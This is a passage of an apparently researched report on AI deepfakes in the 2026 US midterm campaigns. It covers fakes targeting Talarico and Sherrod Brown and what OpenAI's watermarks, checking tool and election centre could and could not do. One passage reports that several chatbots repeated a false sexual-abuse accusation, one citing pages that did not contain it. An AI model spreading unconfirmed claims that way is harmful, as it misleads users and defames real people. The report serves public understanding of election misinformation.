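| Fabrication | Tool | Mark or label | OpenAI's checking tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republican ad with a fake Talarico, by March | Unknown | Small "AI Generated" notice | Not yet open, and can't check video |
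| Ballot box picture, California, June | Google's Gemini | Visible logo and SynthID | Looks only for OpenAI's marks |
| Security camera picture of Talarico's house, 13 October | An OpenAI tool | SynthID | Found the watermark |
| Video of Talarico's supposed accuser, 20 October | Unknown | None reported | Can't check video |
| Fake newscast about Sherrod Brown, October | Unknown | None reported | Can't check video |

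The National Republican Senatorial Committee, the party's Senate campaign arm, made the ad. In it, an AI-generated Talarico speaks to the camera for more than a minute, reading out some of the real candidate's old social media posts. The fake Talarico then adds approvingly, "So true. So true," according to Reuters' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026). Dale, a CNN reporter, quoted an assessment that the video was hyper-realistic apart from a slight mismatch between sound and picture.

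The words "AI Generated" appeared in tiny capitals in the bottom right corner. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the notice "all but invisible" and closer to an admission of wrongdoing than an attempt at transparency, in the group's *Talarico Deepfake Proves Urgent Need for Federal AI Protections*. His criticism seems fair for anyone watching on a phone, but the notice may have satisfied many state laws. More than two dozen states regulate political deepfakes, and The American Prospect reports that most of those laws require only disclosure.

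The Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act, a Senate bill that OpenAI supports, might have covered this ad. The committee could argue that Talarico wrote the posts and that the ad disclosed its use of AI. Talarico could answer that the ad also showed a fabricated reaction to the posts, and that a reasonable viewer would not have seen the disclosure. The bill does not say how large a label must be to keep a realistic video from being deceptive, so a court would have to decide.

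OpenAI's technical measures could have done little about the ad. Sora's rules should have blocked a video of a politician who had not consented, but other companies' generators could make it. Voters needed a notice they could read. They could already tell who was responsible without a watermark, because the committee published the ad under its own name.

Citizens for Sanity also used AI against Talarico, posting six ads over several days. PolitiFact describes one in which a lifelike but dishevelled Talarico preaches in the middle of a street, wearing a sign that reads "God is nonbinary". Most viewers would probably recognise that as mockery. The Senate bill exempts satire, so these ads would be a harder case under it than the Republican committee's more sober one.

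The security camera picture was the only fabrication in the table that OpenAI's measures were designed to catch. On 13 October, an X user posted what was supposedly a time-stamped image from outside Talarico's home near Austin and said it was unverified. Lead Stories' *Image Is NOT Real Time-Stamped Surveillance Camera Footage From James Talarico's House* (2026) reports that OpenAI's tool found a SynthID watermark in the image. The time-stamps on the site's archived links suggest that the check took about ten minutes.

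A classifier from Hive rated the same picture 99.9 percent likely to be AI-generated, so fact-checkers could have identified the fake without the watermark. The watermark showed that the picture had come from an OpenAI tool, but by itself it could not have ruled out that someone had only edited a real photograph in ChatGPT. Lead Stories also searched for news reports of the supposed footage and found none.

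OpenAI's usage rules presumably forbid making a fake like this with its tools, but the tool generated the picture anyway. Stylization started a week later and probably would not have applied, because a picture of a house doesn't depict voting. The watermark could help only people who ran the check or read the fact-check. Everyone else on X saw a post with a disclaimer vague enough to keep the rumour going.

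A week later, on 20 October, the day after early voting began in Texas, an X account posted a much more damaging fake, a video of a man who said that Talarico had sexually assaulted him as a pupil in 2012. Talarico did teach at the school in question. The account used the name of a real former pupil, who told Lead Stories that he was not the man in the video and that Talarico had never abused him and had been a great teacher (*FAKE Video Shows Man Claiming to Be Ex-Student of Democratic Senate Nominee*, 2026). He thought somebody had taken pictures from his Facebook page and animated them.

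Hive's classifier rated the post's two video clips 99.1 and 99.8 percent likely to be AI-generated and also classified the voice as synthetic. The lips did not quite match the words, and the man's body stayed oddly still. The former pupil's denial was stronger evidence, since a high score can be wrong and doesn't show whether an accusation is true.

More than 850,000 people viewed the video on its first day, before X suspended the account, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. The network analysis company Graphika and other researchers linked the video to Storm-1516, a Russian group that had spread a similar false accusation against Tim Walz in 2024. Darren Linvill, a media forensics expert at Clemson University, found that accounts sharing the new material had also shared earlier Storm-1516 videos.

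The Associated Press reported in *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (MPR News, 2026) that copies were still online a week later, some with hundreds of shares. The federal cybersecurity agency, which had publicly identified some Russian videos in earlier elections, did not respond to the AP's request for comment.

Almost 24 hours after the video appeared, NewsGuard asked several chatbots whether anyone had accused Talarico of sexual abuse. Google's Gemini, Google's AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the false claim, and AI Overview cited pages that did not mention it. Jessica Brandt, who wrote the Council on Foreign Relations analysis and used to direct the US government's centre on foreign influence operations, attributes this partly to a "data void", meaning that chatbots can find nothing reliable about a new rumour in its first hours.

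A watermark in the original video would not have prevented those answers, because the mark does not carry over when a chatbot repeats the accusation in text. The chatbots needed a warning that the claim was new and that no reliable source had confirmed it.

It is unclear whether OpenAI's measures applied to the video. Sora had shut down completely by then, so it could have made the clip only if somebody had prepared it weeks in advance. In that case, OpenAI might have been able to trace it with its internal search. If one of OpenAI's speech tools had generated the voice after July, a fact-checker could have checked the soundtrack for a watermark. If another company's software made both the footage and the voice, OpenAI's tools would have found nothing.

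The rule against depicting public figures would not have applied to the video either, since it needed to show only a believable private person, not Talarico.

The video about Sherrod Brown, the Democratic Senate candidate in Ohio, seems to have needed less AI. It imitated a newscast and used pictures of real former members of Brown's staff. Haya Akbik, a former intern, told the AP that the claims attributed to her were "completely made up". Hany Farid, who studies deepfakes, found signs of AI generation or manipulation but called the video a fairly low-tech fake. Even if every AI tool marked its output perfectly, a forger could still use real photographs to support an invented story. Most misleading images on X also work this way.

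### OpenAI's operations centre and the evidence after the vote

OpenAI opened an Election Operations Center in the last week of the campaign. According to Parks (2026), in *OpenAI starts election 'war room' to monitor products during midterm races*, the center was meant to keep OpenAI's models from behaving unexpectedly and to catch users who broke its rules. Josh Lawson, OpenAI's head of civic and strategic risk, said it brought several teams together so they could respond quickly as people went to the polls. WPXI's *OpenAI launches election war room* (2026) reported on election day that the center would stay open until officials had counted all the votes.

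Lawson also promoted the cartoon-like images as a safeguard. Politico gave the example of a request for a photo of long voting lines, which suggests that ChatGPT would now draw that scene as a cartoon.

The centre could spot an OpenAI user requesting dozens of fake ballots and close the account, or tighten a filter within hours. It could not remove a picture from X, and it might never learn of a fake made with another company's generator. In cases like Talarico's, it would probably have been most useful in helping fact-checkers quickly establish whether an OpenAI tool was involved. OpenAI has not said publicly whether it did this for the October video.

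As of early December, OpenAI does not seem to have published an account of the midterms like the one it released three days after the 2024 election. There also appear to be no public figures on how many people used the checking tool during the campaign, how often it found a mark, or how many election images with OpenAI's marks circulated on social networks.

Outside counts give only a rough idea of the wider problem. EconoTimes reported that by 26 October NewsGuard had recorded 32 false claims about the midterms and 432 appearances of those claims across 12 platforms. NewsGuard's tracker doesn't show how many involved AI, and the number of appearances doesn't measure how many people saw them.

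Better data on political ads would not be hard to collect. When Brennen and colleagues tried to count AI use in the 2024 campaign, Google and Meta already recorded which political ads advertisers had declared as digitally created, but left that information out of the data researchers could download. Adding a yes-or-no column for it would have saved the researchers months of searching by hand. The column would still have missed undeclared fakes and ordinary posts, including both October fakes about Talarico.

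Fact-checkers kept using the watermark after the vote. On 27 November, Lead Stories' *AI Watermarks In Pictures Of Trump, Natalie Harp On 'Intimate Thanksgiving Getaway'* (2026) found that pictures of the president embracing an assistant on a golf course were fake. The pictures had a SynthID watermark, apparently OpenAI's, so its tools could probably still make realistic fakes of the president.
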